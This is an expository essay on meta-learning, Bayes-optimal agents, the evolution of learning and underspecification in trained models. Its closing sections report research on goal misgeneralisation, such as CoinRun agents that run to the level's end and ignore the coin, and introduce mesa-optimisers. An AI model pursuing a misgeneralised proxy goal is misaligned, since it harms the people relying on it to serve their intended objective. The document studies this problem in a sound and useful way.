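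Training an agent is harder than training a predictor because the agent's actions affect what it observes, so its training data change as its policy improves. The engineers also have no examples of optimal behaviour for it to copy. Ortega and colleagues instead have the network estimate the future reward of each action, while training moves gradually from random actions to those with the highest estimates. They warn that in the worst case, when every history must be treated differently, the number of cases the network must learn during training grows exponentially with the length of the agent's lifetime.

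### Comparing networks with exact solutions

The following year, Mikulik and colleagues tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough to have known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks: three with coins, three with three-sided dice, two with exponentially distributed numbers and two with normally distributed numbers. The other four had two levers, with payoffs of 0 or 1 in two tasks and normally distributed payoffs in the other two. Each episode lasted 20 steps and had new hidden parameters. They trained LSTMs, recurrent networks designed to retain information over many steps, and repeated the training ten times for each task.

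On the prediction tasks, the researchers gave a network and the exact Bayesian predictor the same observations and measured how far their predictions diverged. On the lever tasks, they compared expected rewards, since several policies can be equally good. The trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal agents on both measures. Training runs that started from different random weights also converged on the same behaviour. Replacing the LSTMs with networks that saw only a short window of recent steps sharply reduced performance.

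Two agents can behave alike while working differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. For a coin, the exact predictor's state is its counts of heads and tails. An LSTM's state was a list of 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the lever tasks. They trained a small network to translate one agent's states into the other's, then put each translated state into the second agent and checked whether that agent gave the same output as the first. If it does so throughout an episode, the second agent can simulate the first.

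The exact agents simulated the trained LSTMs well, but the LSTMs did not always simulate the exact agents. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTMs kept information they did not need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts, so they put the exact predictor in the same state. They may put an LSTM in two different states, and the counts alone don't determine which. Training gave the LSTMs no reason to forget the order of the flips.

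Comparing states gives weaker evidence than comparing behaviour. In the lever tasks, even the states of untrained networks translated well into those of the exact agent. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that a large random recurrent network gives nearly every history a distinct state, which in effect records the history. If so, the translating network can do the counting from that record, and a good translation doesn't show that the LSTM was keeping count.

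All 14 tasks also had optimal solutions that researchers knew how to compute, and the networks were large enough to represent those solutions. Mikulik and colleagues left open what meta-learning produces when either condition fails. Genewein and colleagues later made prediction harder by changing a coin's bias at hidden moments during a sequence. Their best LSTMs and transformers still performed nearly as well as exact Bayesian algorithms on sequences of 256 tosses, the length used in training, but did worse on sequences of up to 4,096.

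### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Large language models also adapt while their weights stay fixed. If a prompt contains several worked examples, the model often handles the next case correctly. This is called in-context learning, and many researchers have proposed that it is approximately Bayesian inference. Most such models are transformers, which can access the whole prompt directly instead of compressing it into a running memory.

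Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They used data whose order does not matter, such as repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian who treats the order as irrelevant should not change her prediction, on average, by imagining further tosses, which is called the martingale property. Say she started by considering every bias of the coin equally likely and has seen one head, so she predicts heads with probability 2/3. If she imagines another head, her prediction rises to 3/4, and if she imagines a tail, it falls to 1/2. Weighted by her own probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, these predictions average to 2/3.

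Falck and colleagues tested the property by having Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generate data, and found violations in certain settings. The property held over short runs of generated data, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

The results count against the claim that these models treat such data as independent draws from one unknown source, but they don't rule out Bayesian inference under a different prior. Someone who thinks a coin's bias might change at any moment will predict the next toss confidently after a long run of heads, but will be less sure about the hundredth toss from now. Her predictions violate the martingale property even though she follows Bayes' rule, and so do those of the exact algorithms that Genewein and colleagues used as their standard. A model trained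 on documents that change topic without warning could reasonably allow for changes in its predictions too. Testing whether it does so in a Bayesian way is hard, because nobody can write down the distribution of its training text. All four tested models are also several generations old.

The Bayesian account has done much better for small transformers trained on distributions that researchers designed. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports transformers that match exact posteriors to between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a bit on tasks where memorisation was impossible. Simple feedforward networks of similar capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) used regression, in which a model predicts one number from several others. After training on 12.8 million prompts, a transformer's outputs implied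 regression coefficients that followed those of the optimal Bayesian mixture.

In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) calculated how a Bayesian predictor would behave in unfamiliar conditions, then tested whether trained transformers behaved the same way. In one test, the training sequences used 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of components that evolved independently. They then scrambled the symbols' labels, which made the components appear to depend on each other. A Bayesian predictor that assumes independence can never fully adapt to this, and its calculated penalty was 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's penalty was 2.309 bits, compared with 2.299 for the exact Bayesian predictor on the same sequences. This match is stronger evidence than accurate predictions would be, because many sensible methods predict well but few should have the same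 penalty when they fail to adapt.

Network size also mattered in their experiments. In a version with 16 symbols, the pairing of components changed with every sequence, so the transformer had to work it out each time. Two-layer transformers lost 0.134 and 0.143 bits per symbol compared with a predictor that knew the source exactly. A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs lost 0.124, so the small networks gained nothing from the pairing. Eight-layer networks with more training lost 0.040, close to the optimum of 0.038.

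Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss does not establish that a transformer computes a posterior. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) explain in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* why predictions may not settle the question. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair and someone who thinks every bias is equally likely hold very different beliefs, but both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads.

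To tell such cases apart, Aswadi and colleagues have the transformer continue the same prompt many times. When the prompt is a string of ones and zeros, the share of ones in a long continuation settles near some value, and the spread of these values across continuations gives the posterior that the transformer's predictions imply. For a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros, this closely followed the exact posterior. On regression prompts unlike the training data, the posterior obtained this way matched neither of the two they had calculated for comparison. They do not know whether the transformer had stopped behaving like either of those two or the method had failed. The method requires that the order of the data eventually stops mattering in the continuations, and Falck and colleagues' results suggest that language models may not meet this condition.

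Even when the method works, it cannot show that a transformer stores a posterior or calculates with one, because it uses only outputs. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network. Aswadi and colleagues cite work by Shai and colleagues, who trained a simple linear readout on a transformer's internal activity and recovered the exact posterior over the hidden state of the process that generated its data. This shows that the information is present in a readily usable form but, as with the LSTMs, it doesn't show that the network uses it.

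Engineers who want a posterior can train a network to produce one. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained transformers to take in a dataset and output samples from the posterior of a standard statistical model. The samples were similar in quality to those from leading conventional methods. The factory's objective doesn't require a posterior. It rewards a robot for finding the kettle quickly, whether the robot calculates probabilities or follows a rule that leads it to the same cupboards.

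## When the best program learns on the job and when it does not

A Bayes-optimal agent does not always explore, and its experience does not always change what it does. In the example with two levers and certain rewards, let p be the probability of world 1, where lever A pays, and let p be at least one half. Over a lifetime of T pulls, switching to B after a failure beats always pulling A only in world 2, where it earns T − 1 instead of 0, so learning gains an average of

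$$(1-p)(T-1)$$

With p = 0.7 and T = 100, this gain is the 29.7 points found earlier. The gain is zero if p = 1, because the agent has nothing to find out, and zero if T = 1, because it has no pulls left to use what it found. If p is 0.999, learning adds less than a tenth of a point over 100 pulls.

Learning can't lower the score in this example, because the first pull is the one the stubborn policy would make anyway. But a robot in a new kitchen usually has to give something up to get information, such as the minutes it spends opening cupboards. In cases like that, the best program may be one that never explores.

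### The price of a trial pull

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied a case where the unknown option pays less on average than the known one. One lever always pays 0. The other pays random amounts with mean μ and standard deviation $\sigma_l$. This mean stays the same throughout the agent's lifetime but varies between worlds, following a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$.

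The agent pulls the uncertain lever n times and estimates μ. It then stays with that lever for the rest of its life if the estimate is above zero, and otherwise takes the lever that pays 0. The best number of trial pulls is

$$n^{*} = \text{argmax}_n \left[ -n + (T-n)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mu \cdot p(\hat{\mu} > 0)\big] \right]$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the estimate after n pulls. The term −n is the price of the trials, since each loses 1 on average. The other term is what the agent expects to earn afterwards, which is μ per pull if its estimate came out positive and nothing if it did not.

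The answer depends on how much the worlds differ ($\sigma_p$), how hard it is to learn which world this is ($\sigma_l$), and how long the agent lives (T). To see how strongly, suppose there is no noise, so one pull reveals μ exactly. The expected score from trying the lever once is then

$$-1 + (T-1)\left[\sigma_p\, \varphi(1/\sigma_p) - \Phi(-1/\sigma_p)\right]$$

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The bracket is the average of μ over all worlds, with every negative μ counted as zero. For $\sigma_p = 1$ it is 0.2420 − 0.1587 = 0.0833, so each later pull adds about a twelfth of a point on average. Twelve later pulls add 0.9998, just short of the 1 point that the trial loses on average, so the trial raises the expected total only if the agent has at least 14 pulls in total, including the trial.

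| Spread of μ ($\sigma_p$) | Chance that the uncertain lever is better | Gain per later pull | Shortest lifetime at which a trial pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 4 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.0833 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.00425 | 237 |

Halving the spread from 1 to 0.5 makes the required lifetime about 17 times longer. An agent with a spread of 0.5 and a lifetime of 100 should therefore take the payoff of zero every time, even though it will fail to discover a better lever in about one world in 44.

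Noise further increases the lifetime needed to make a trial worthwhile. With $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$ both equal to 1, the agent should move its estimate only halfway from −1 towards the first payoff, so after one trial it stays with the lever only if that payoff was above 1. The minimum lifetime rises from 14 pulls to 41. For a lifetime of 100 pulls, the best number of trials is two.

Lange and Sprekeler call their solution Bayes-optimal, but it fixes the number of trials in advance. A fully Bayes-optimal agent would decide after each pull whether to try again, so it would start exploring at somewhat shorter lifetimes. With a lifetime of 40 pulls, for example, one trial followed by a final choice does slightly worse than not exploring, while one trial with the option of a second does better. Without noise the two solutions agree, because the first pull reveals the arm's value.

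### Networks that learned not to learn

To test whether the outer training loop would, on its own, produce networks that learn only when learning improves expected performance, Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks across a grid of values for $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_l$. At each step a network received its last action, its last reward and the time, but neither standard deviation. They then tested the networks with the uncertain lever's mean fixed at −1, so that every pull of that lever counted as exploration.

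The trained networks behaved much as the formula predicted. Under some conditions they tried the uncertain lever before choosing, and under others they took the lever that paid zero from the start. With longer lifetimes, learning also appeared in harder conditions. In a network that learned, the activity settled into one of two patterns depending on which lever was better, while in one that didn't, it settled into the same pattern either way.

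Near the boundary, the outcome also depended on a network's random starting weights. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights, for a lifetime of 100 pulls and in conditions that slightly favoured learning. Some explored and learned, while others never pulled the uncertain lever. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike.

The formula suggests why. With $\sigma_p = 1$, $\sigma_l = 1.73$ and a lifetime of 130, making three trial pulls scores 0.19 higher than making none, but making two scores 0.03 lower than none, and making one scores 0.45 lower. Training improves a network in small steps, and for a network that doesn't explore, a small step towards exploring lowers the score. So when training produces a program that does not learn, engineers can't conclude that learning wouldn't raise the score.

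### Built for one lifetime and used for another

Training an agent for the wrong lifetime can produce the wrong kind of program. In the noise-free case with a spread of 1, the best program for 10 pulls never tries the uncertain lever. If the agent runs for 1,000 pulls instead, it forgoes 82 points on average. The best program for 1,000 pulls starts by trying the lever, and if the agent stops after 5 pulls, it scores 0.67 points less on average than if it had never tried it. Underestimating the lifetime therefore loses far more points here than overestimating it, although a trial that could break the robot would change that.

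An uncertain lifetime can also change when the agent should explore. Suppose the agent is equally likely to get 2 pulls or 30. If it tries the lever at once, it gains 0.25 on average. If it takes the zero twice and tries the lever only if it is still running, it gains 0.62 on average, because it then knows it has 28 pulls left.

Lange and Sprekeler found the same sensitivity in a maze of six by six squares. A small reward was always in the same place, a medium one could be in any of five places, and a large one could be in any of eleven places along the far edges. After reaching a reward, the agent returned to the start and could set out again. Agents trained for short lifetimes walked to the small reward over and over. Agents trained for longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those trained for still longer ones searched for the large reward. They also kept track of time, and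 turned to the small reward when too few steps remained to reach the better one.

When the researchers tested these agents over lifetimes they had not trained for, the reward per step fell as the difference between the training and test lifetimes grew. An agent trained on short lifetimes had no incentive to search the far edges during training, and its program included no rule for starting to do so when it had more time.

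Lange and Sprekeler point out a difficulty for robotics. Engineers who move a robot from simulation to the real world want it to adapt within a few steps, before it damages itself. But training it over a short horizon for that reason also pushes it towards a fixed routine or too little exploration.

### Instinct and learning in animals

Biologists had worked on the same problem for decades, with natural selection in place of the designer. In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens separated change between generations from change within a lifetime, which earlier discussions had often confused. Learning helps most when an animal's world differs from its parents' world, which makes inherited habits unreliable, but stays much the same during the animal's own life, so that its experience remains a reliable guide.

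Suppose a fixed action is right in a fraction f of lifetimes, and learning from experience identifies the right action with probability r. If learning doesn't itself reduce performance, it is better than the fixed action only when r exceeds f. The fixed action may therefore still be better in an environment that changes a great deal, if experience is even less reliable.

In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) varied how reliable experience was and how often the best action stayed the same over 30 generations of fruit flies. Some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning* (2014), they asked which associations animals come to learn easily. According to the review *Origins of Knowledge*, they paired an unpleasant taste with a colour or an odour for dozens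 of generations, and found that the reliability of these associations shaped what the flies' descendants could learn. Such experiments are valuable because, as Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out, comparisons between living species require many assumptions about an evolutionary past that is often unknowable.

Simulations can also vary the lifetime. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, Kozielska and Weissing (2024) simulated populations of 1,000 foragers, each with a small neural network that predicted how nourishing a food item was from a cue such as its colour. A forager could spend the first part of its life sampling food and adjusting its network, but it ate nothing while it sampled.

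When the link between cues and food shifted slightly every 100 generations, foragers that could not learn chose as well as those that could, and ate more because they spent no time learning. When the link shifted a long way every generation, foragers without learning did no better than random choice. When the length of the learning period could evolve, it settled at around 17 of 500 time steps in environments that changed every generation. When the lifespan was only 50 steps, learning was less likely to evolve.

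Kozielska and Weissing found that learning evolved less readily when good food was scarce, although they had expected it to matter most then because bad choices would do more harm. Most of the items a forager sampled were worthless, and it learned little from them about where the good ones were. A designer therefore has to consider how much the robot can learn from its trials, as well as how much it could gain from that knowledge.

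They also faced a version of the problem that trapped some of Lange and Sprekeler's networks. Sampling doesn't help a forager until its network can use the information, so the learning period could shrink to zero before learning became worthwhile. To prevent this, they fixed the learning period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations.

Researchers disagree about how lifespan affects investment in learning. Kozielska and Weissing knew of only two earlier models of this effect. One likewise predicted that short-lived animals should invest less in learning. In the other, by Liedtke and Fromhage, learning reduced the time an animal needed to handle each food item, and investment was highest at short and intermediate lifespans.

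A long life can favour fixed behaviour if the environment keeps changing. *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment* models organisms that adjust to cues while growing up and then live as adults. Development that ignores cues evolves only in a narrow range of conditions, when one environment is more common than the other and either adulthood is long or cues are unreliable. Over a long adulthood, the organism will spend most of its time in the more common environment, whatever it saw when young. Lange and Sprekeler's result that longer lives favour learning assumes that what the agent learns stays true for the rest of its life.

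### Learning as a help to the search

So far we have considered learning only as a way to raise the score of the program that uses it. Learning may also help evolution, or an engineer, find a good program. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, using an environment that never changes.

Hinton and Nowlan simulated organisms with 20 possible neural connections, each controlled by one gene. Only one setting of all 20 gave any advantage, so evolution without learning had to find a single combination among about a million, with no reward for getting close. Hinton and Nowlan then allowed a third form of each gene, which left the connection undecided. During its life, an organism tried random settings for its undecided connections and stopped if it found the right combination. The sooner it succeeded, the more likely it was to reproduce.

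In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, an organism with 10 correct genes and 10 undecided ones has about a 62% chance of finding the good network in 1,000 tries. Selection can therefore reward it for being half right, even though its offspring inherit nothing it learned. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Evolution found the good network in the simulation only when organisms could learn.

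The environment in this simulation is completely predictable, which corresponds to p = 1 in the two-lever example. The best organism has all 20 connections correct at birth and learns nothing. Hinton and Nowlan distinguished the effect from the usual argument that learning helps animals cope with unpredictable surroundings.

Selection does little to remove learning once organisms can learn the right network quickly. An organism with three undecided genes needs eight tries on average, which gives it a fitness of about 19.85 under the simulation's scoring rule, compared with 20 for one born with the right network. Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that usually the wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations, but about 45% of the genes remain undecided.

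Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argued that the 1987 simulation had shown only that selection favours the ability to learn. The Baldwin effect requires the learned behaviour to become innate. They ran the simulation many times, each time until all members of the population were genetically identical. With learning, the fully correct genotype took over in about 17% of runs, after some 2,000 generations on average. They estimated the chance of this happening without learning at roughly one in 11 million. Learning helped evolution reach the innate solution, but most runs ended with at least one gene permanently wrong or undecided.

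How much learning helped also depended on the starting population and on how easy learning was. If undecided genes were rare at the start, learning reduced the chance of reaching the correct genotype. Learning also helped less if organisms had too many tries, because those with a few undecided genes then did almost as well as those born with the right network. The best limit was about 256 tries, far below the 1,000 that Hinton and Nowlan had allowed.

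In *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, Turney complained that researchers in evolutionary computation had emphasised the benefits of learning and neglected its drawbacks. Learning takes energy and computing time, leaves the learner vulnerable until it has finished, and fails if the right experience never comes. An animal that has to learn by trial and error to avoid snakes may be killed before it learns. Turney expected learning to be most useful when a behaviour is new, and instinct to replace it later if the environment is stable enough.

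Researchers still disagree about whether learning speeds up the search in practice. Pagliuca (2023), in *Learning and evolution*, lists many studies on each side and objects that most of them ignore the amount of computation used. A thousand tries within one simulated lifetime take machine time that the engineers could have used to test more programs.

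## Why the objective does not pick out one learning algorithm

Even when learning on the job raises the expected score, the designer has to decide how the robot should learn. Researchers have long argued over whether a robot should be Bayesian, whether it should use reinforcement learning, and how much knowledge engineers should build into it. Kaelbling called these "religious arguments" and thought that specifying the distribution of environments would end them, because some program must then be optimal.

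An optimal program exists, but the objective ranks programs only by their expected performance, and many programs can share the top score. Some of them learn in quite different ways, and the objective gives the designer no reason to prefer one to another.

### Histories that never happen

A policy's score in a world depends on how likely each complete history is there and how much reward it brings:

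$$V(\pi, w) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid \pi, w)\, R_w(h)$$

Here h runs over complete lifetimes and $R_w(h)$ is the total reward from h in world w. A history with probability zero adds nothing to the sum. Two policies have equal scores if they choose the same action after every history that one of them could meet in the support, the set of worlds with positive probability. They start with the same action and face the same possible observations, so they also agree on the second action, and so on to the end of the lifetime. Each history therefore has the same probability under both policies in every world in the support. The policies may act differently after histories that neither could meet there, but this does not affect their scores.

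In the two-lever example with certain rewards, this leaves almost all of the policy unspecified. A deterministic policy specifies a lever for each sequence of rewards the agent might have seen so far. Over 100 pulls there are $2^{100} - 1$ such sequences, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. But an agent that starts with A and moves to B after a failure will see only an unbroken run of 1s, or a 0 followed by 1s. That makes 199 sequences, including the empty one at the start. Choosing the wrong lever after any of these lowers the expected score, but the choice of lever after any other sequence has no effect on it.

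Specifying the whole policy would still not determine the program, because an engineer could produce the same policy with Bayes' rule, a lookup table or a rule of thumb. Policies that behave differently in histories that do occur can also have the same expected performance, as some of the mail sorter's sequences did. If the two lever worlds were equally likely, an agent could start with either lever and score 99.5.

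### Three programs that score 99.7

Go back to probabilities of 0.7 for world 1, where only A pays, and 0.3 for world 2, where only B pays. Consider three programs that all start with A:

- The switching program changes levers after any failure and otherwise stays where it is.
- The committing program decides once. If the first pull pays, it pulls A for ever, and if not, it pulls B for ever.
- The tallying program adds 1 to a running tally whenever A pays or B fails, and subtracts 1 whenever A fails or B pays. It pulls A when the tally is zero or more.

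In both worlds, all three behave exactly as the original switching policy did, so they also score 99.7, the highest possible. They would still tie if the average were replaced by a worst case, or by the more risk-averse measure that Kaelbling would accept, because their scores match in each world.

Now suppose A pays with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, a world that the designer's distribution leaves out. The switching program pulls A next if A has just paid or B has just failed. Whichever it has just pulled, the chance that it pulls A next is 0.8. From the second pull onwards, it therefore earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 per pull on average. Its expected total is 0.8 + 99 × 0.68, or about 68.1.

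The committing program has the same average but a much wider spread. Its first pull pays four times in five, in which case it stays with A and its expected total is 80.2. Otherwise it uses the worse lever for all remaining pulls, and its expected total is 19.8.

The tally goes up with probability 0.8 and down with probability 0.2, whichever lever the program pulls. The chance that it ever falls to −k is (0.2/0.8)<sup>k</sup>, and a tally that reaches a given negative value takes that value 1/(0.8 − 0.2) = 5/3 times on average. The expected number of pulls of B is therefore

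$$\tfrac{5}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{1}{64} + \cdots\right) = \tfrac{5}{9}$$

Each of those pulls loses 0.6 on average, so the program scores 80 − 0.6 × 5/9, or about 79.7. (The formula assumes an unlimited lifetime, but over 100 pulls the difference is negligible.)

In another world outside the support, A gives a reward every time for the first 50 pulls, and after that only B does. The switching program misses the reward on only one pull and scores 99. The committing program keeps pulling A throughout and scores 50. The tallying program has a tally of 50 when A stops giving rewards, and each failure lowers the tally by only 1, so it is still pulling A when its lifetime ends and also scores 50.

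| Program | Worlds in the distribution | A pays 80%, B pays 20% | A pays for 50 pulls, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 99.7 | 68.1 | 99 |
| Committing | 99.7 | 68.1 | 50 |
| Tallying | 99.7 | 79.7 | 50 |

Because the tallying program keeps all the evidence, it does well with noisy levers but badly after the change.

Both programs achieve the highest possible score on the objective, so someone who wants a Bayesian robot could choose the tallying program, and someone who prefers simple reflexes could choose the switching program. The tallying program would be the Bayes-optimal policy if the levers paid out 80% and 20% of the time, with the same odds of 7 to 3 that A is the better one. Each result would then multiply or divide those odds by 4, so a tally of −1 would be enough to favour B.

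If both engineers are sure of the distribution, they have nothing to argue about, because their robots will never behave differently. If either suspects that the levers might be noisy or might change, the choice of program matters, and the objective doesn't determine which one to choose. Kaelbling said that specifying the distribution is hard, and conceded that engineers would still disagree about how to find an optimal program. But even engineers who had specified the distribution and found the optimal programs could disagree about which one to ship.

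### Attempts to break the tie

A designer could choose between the programs by the computation each one needs. The switching program needs one bit of memory to record which lever it is on, the committing program needs three internal states, and the tally needs eight bits. A designer who wants to minimise memory will pick the switching program. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez list several considerations that could help choose between programs with equal scores, including how much work the engineers have to do, how much computation the factory uses and how efficiently the program runs. They also want people to be able to debug the robot, understand its behaviour and make guarantees about its safety.

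A memory penalty shrinks the set of best programs but need not reduce it to one. The original switching policy, which never returns to A after a failure, also needs one bit and scores 99.7. With the noisy levers, its first failure comes on the fifth pull of A on average, and it then stays on the worse lever permanently. It scores about 23.0, against 68.1 for the program that can switch back. The memory penalty is the same for both programs, and it rules out the tallying program, which performs best with noisy levers.

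A designer could break ties by including noisy and changing levers in the distribution from the start. With enough variety, every sequence of rewards would have some chance of occurring, so a program's choice after each one would affect its score, and programs that choose differently would tie for the exact optimum only by coincidence. But the differences in score can be tiny. Suppose the designer gives the noisy world a probability of 0.01 and scales down the probabilities of the other two worlds to make room. The tallying program now scores 99.50 and the other two programs 99.38, a gap of about 0.12 points in 100. An engineer who tests all three programs in the same 100 randomly drawn worlds has a 37% chance of never drawing the noisy one, and in that case will see them tie every time. Even a very wide distribution can't separate two programs that compute the same policy in different ways.

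Engineers who train a program do not have to choose between equally high-scoring solutions themselves, because the training method settles which one goes into the robot. Every method reaches some of these solutions more easily than others, a tendency called its inductive bias, and the designer may not know which ones it favours. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez describe an extreme case in which engineers run a general-purpose algorithm in simulation with as little built-in knowledge as possible. If the robots will have to adapt to their homes, this factory process must produce the learning algorithm they use. Whether that algorithm resembles the switching program or the tally depends on the bias of the process, unless the two score differently in the simulated worlds.

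### Equal scores, different models

Researchers can test how far a training method determines the resulting model by training the same model several times and comparing the results. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* for models that classify images, diagnose disease and process text. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

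They distinguish underspecification from a better-known failure, in which the training data contain a misleading cue. Doctors sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and a model trained on such photographs has to use the ink to get the best score. Every well-trained model will have the same defect. With underspecification, a model without the defect could score just as well, and training may or may not produce such a model.

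Their simplest example is an epidemic. A standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time D for which a person is infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only that difference. Say it is 0.2 per day. A β of 0.4 with a D of 5 days fits, and so does a β of 0.25 with a D of 20 days. The share of the population infected at the peak is

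$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

which is about 15% for the first pair and 48% for the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data from a simulated epidemic, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started.

They found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones. Pre-training a larger model on far more images raised accuracy but did not remove the variation.

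Some of their other cases have more practical importance. Ten models for detecting eye disease gave similar results on photographs from the cameras used in training, but varied more on photographs from a new type of camera. Another experiment used 100 versions of the language model BERT, trained to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate on the standard test, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

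The pattern in these older models persists in current ones. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on a speech recogniser built on a language model and trained with six different seeds. The six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another on held-out recordings from the training source, but spread over 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. With a decoder about four times as large and three seeds, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points. These ranges are rough because there were so few runs, but for both decoders the range was more than 40 times as wide on Common Voice.

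Some evidence also suggests that larger models agree more. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of language models trained from different seeds. The predictions became similar early in training and then moved apart. They slowly became similar again in larger models, and faster as size increased, but never did in the smaller ones. Agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones, as we would expect if training mostly improves the predictions a model makes most often.

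Models that behave alike may still work differently inside. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how small language models learn to distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. Copies of a 14-million-parameter model trained from different random seeds improved at this along very similar paths. But the most important attention heads, components that carry information between words, were in different layers in different copies.

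### Capable agents with the wrong goal

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may act incompetently, or it may competently pursue a goal that its designer didn't intend. The second failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) formally defined it and gave the first experimental demonstrations. One demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent aiming for the end would earn as much reward as one aiming for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

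Similar failures occurred in mazes. Agents trained to find a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line when later offered both. Other agents were rewarded for opening chests with keys, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys, though they could use only half of them.

This behaviour was consistent across random seeds, unlike the variation that D'Amour and colleagues measured. So a training method's bias can reliably select one solution, but here it selected the wrong one. The bias even differed between two parts of the same agent, the "actor", which chooses the moves, and the "critic", which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave the highest value to positions next to the wall at the end of a level, where the coin had been. When the researchers made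 that wall passable, the actor kept moving right and went through every one of the 114 times it got there.

The distinction matters for safety because this problem can get worse as an agent becomes more capable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. Improving the world model usually makes the agent more competent, but if the reward model is wrong, the agent will also get better at pursuing the wrong thing.

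When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agents became much better at going for the coin. This seems to support the reply that a wider distribution removes the tie, but there is no reason to expect 2% to be enough in every environment.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a general version of the point about small differences in score. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels distinguish the true goal from a substitute, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually is. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, it accepts this agent whenever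 α is no larger than ε. With α = 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average in training. It can still lose more than 0.9 on average after deployment, if every level there distinguishes the two goals and ignoring the true one loses more than 0.9 on each.

The theorem shows only that training could return such an agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether it does by training agents in three kinds of maze and varying the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in two of the mazes kept pursuing the substitute until about 10% of levels were distinguishing levels. In the third, they stopped at about 1%. The proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, which replaces the average with a different objective.

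### Whether the chosen program has a goal of its own

Saying that the CoinRun agent had the goal of moving right describes its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues also define goals by behaviour. Their formal test checks whether an agent's path is easier to explain as an attempt to earn some reward or as the output of an arbitrary mechanical rule. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for the path of a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck.

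In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use a stricter standard. They call a system an optimiser only if it contains an explicit objective and searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so; its designer did the searching. Similarly, training searches for a good network, and the network it finds may or may not search as well. If the network is itself an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser and its objective a mesa-objective.

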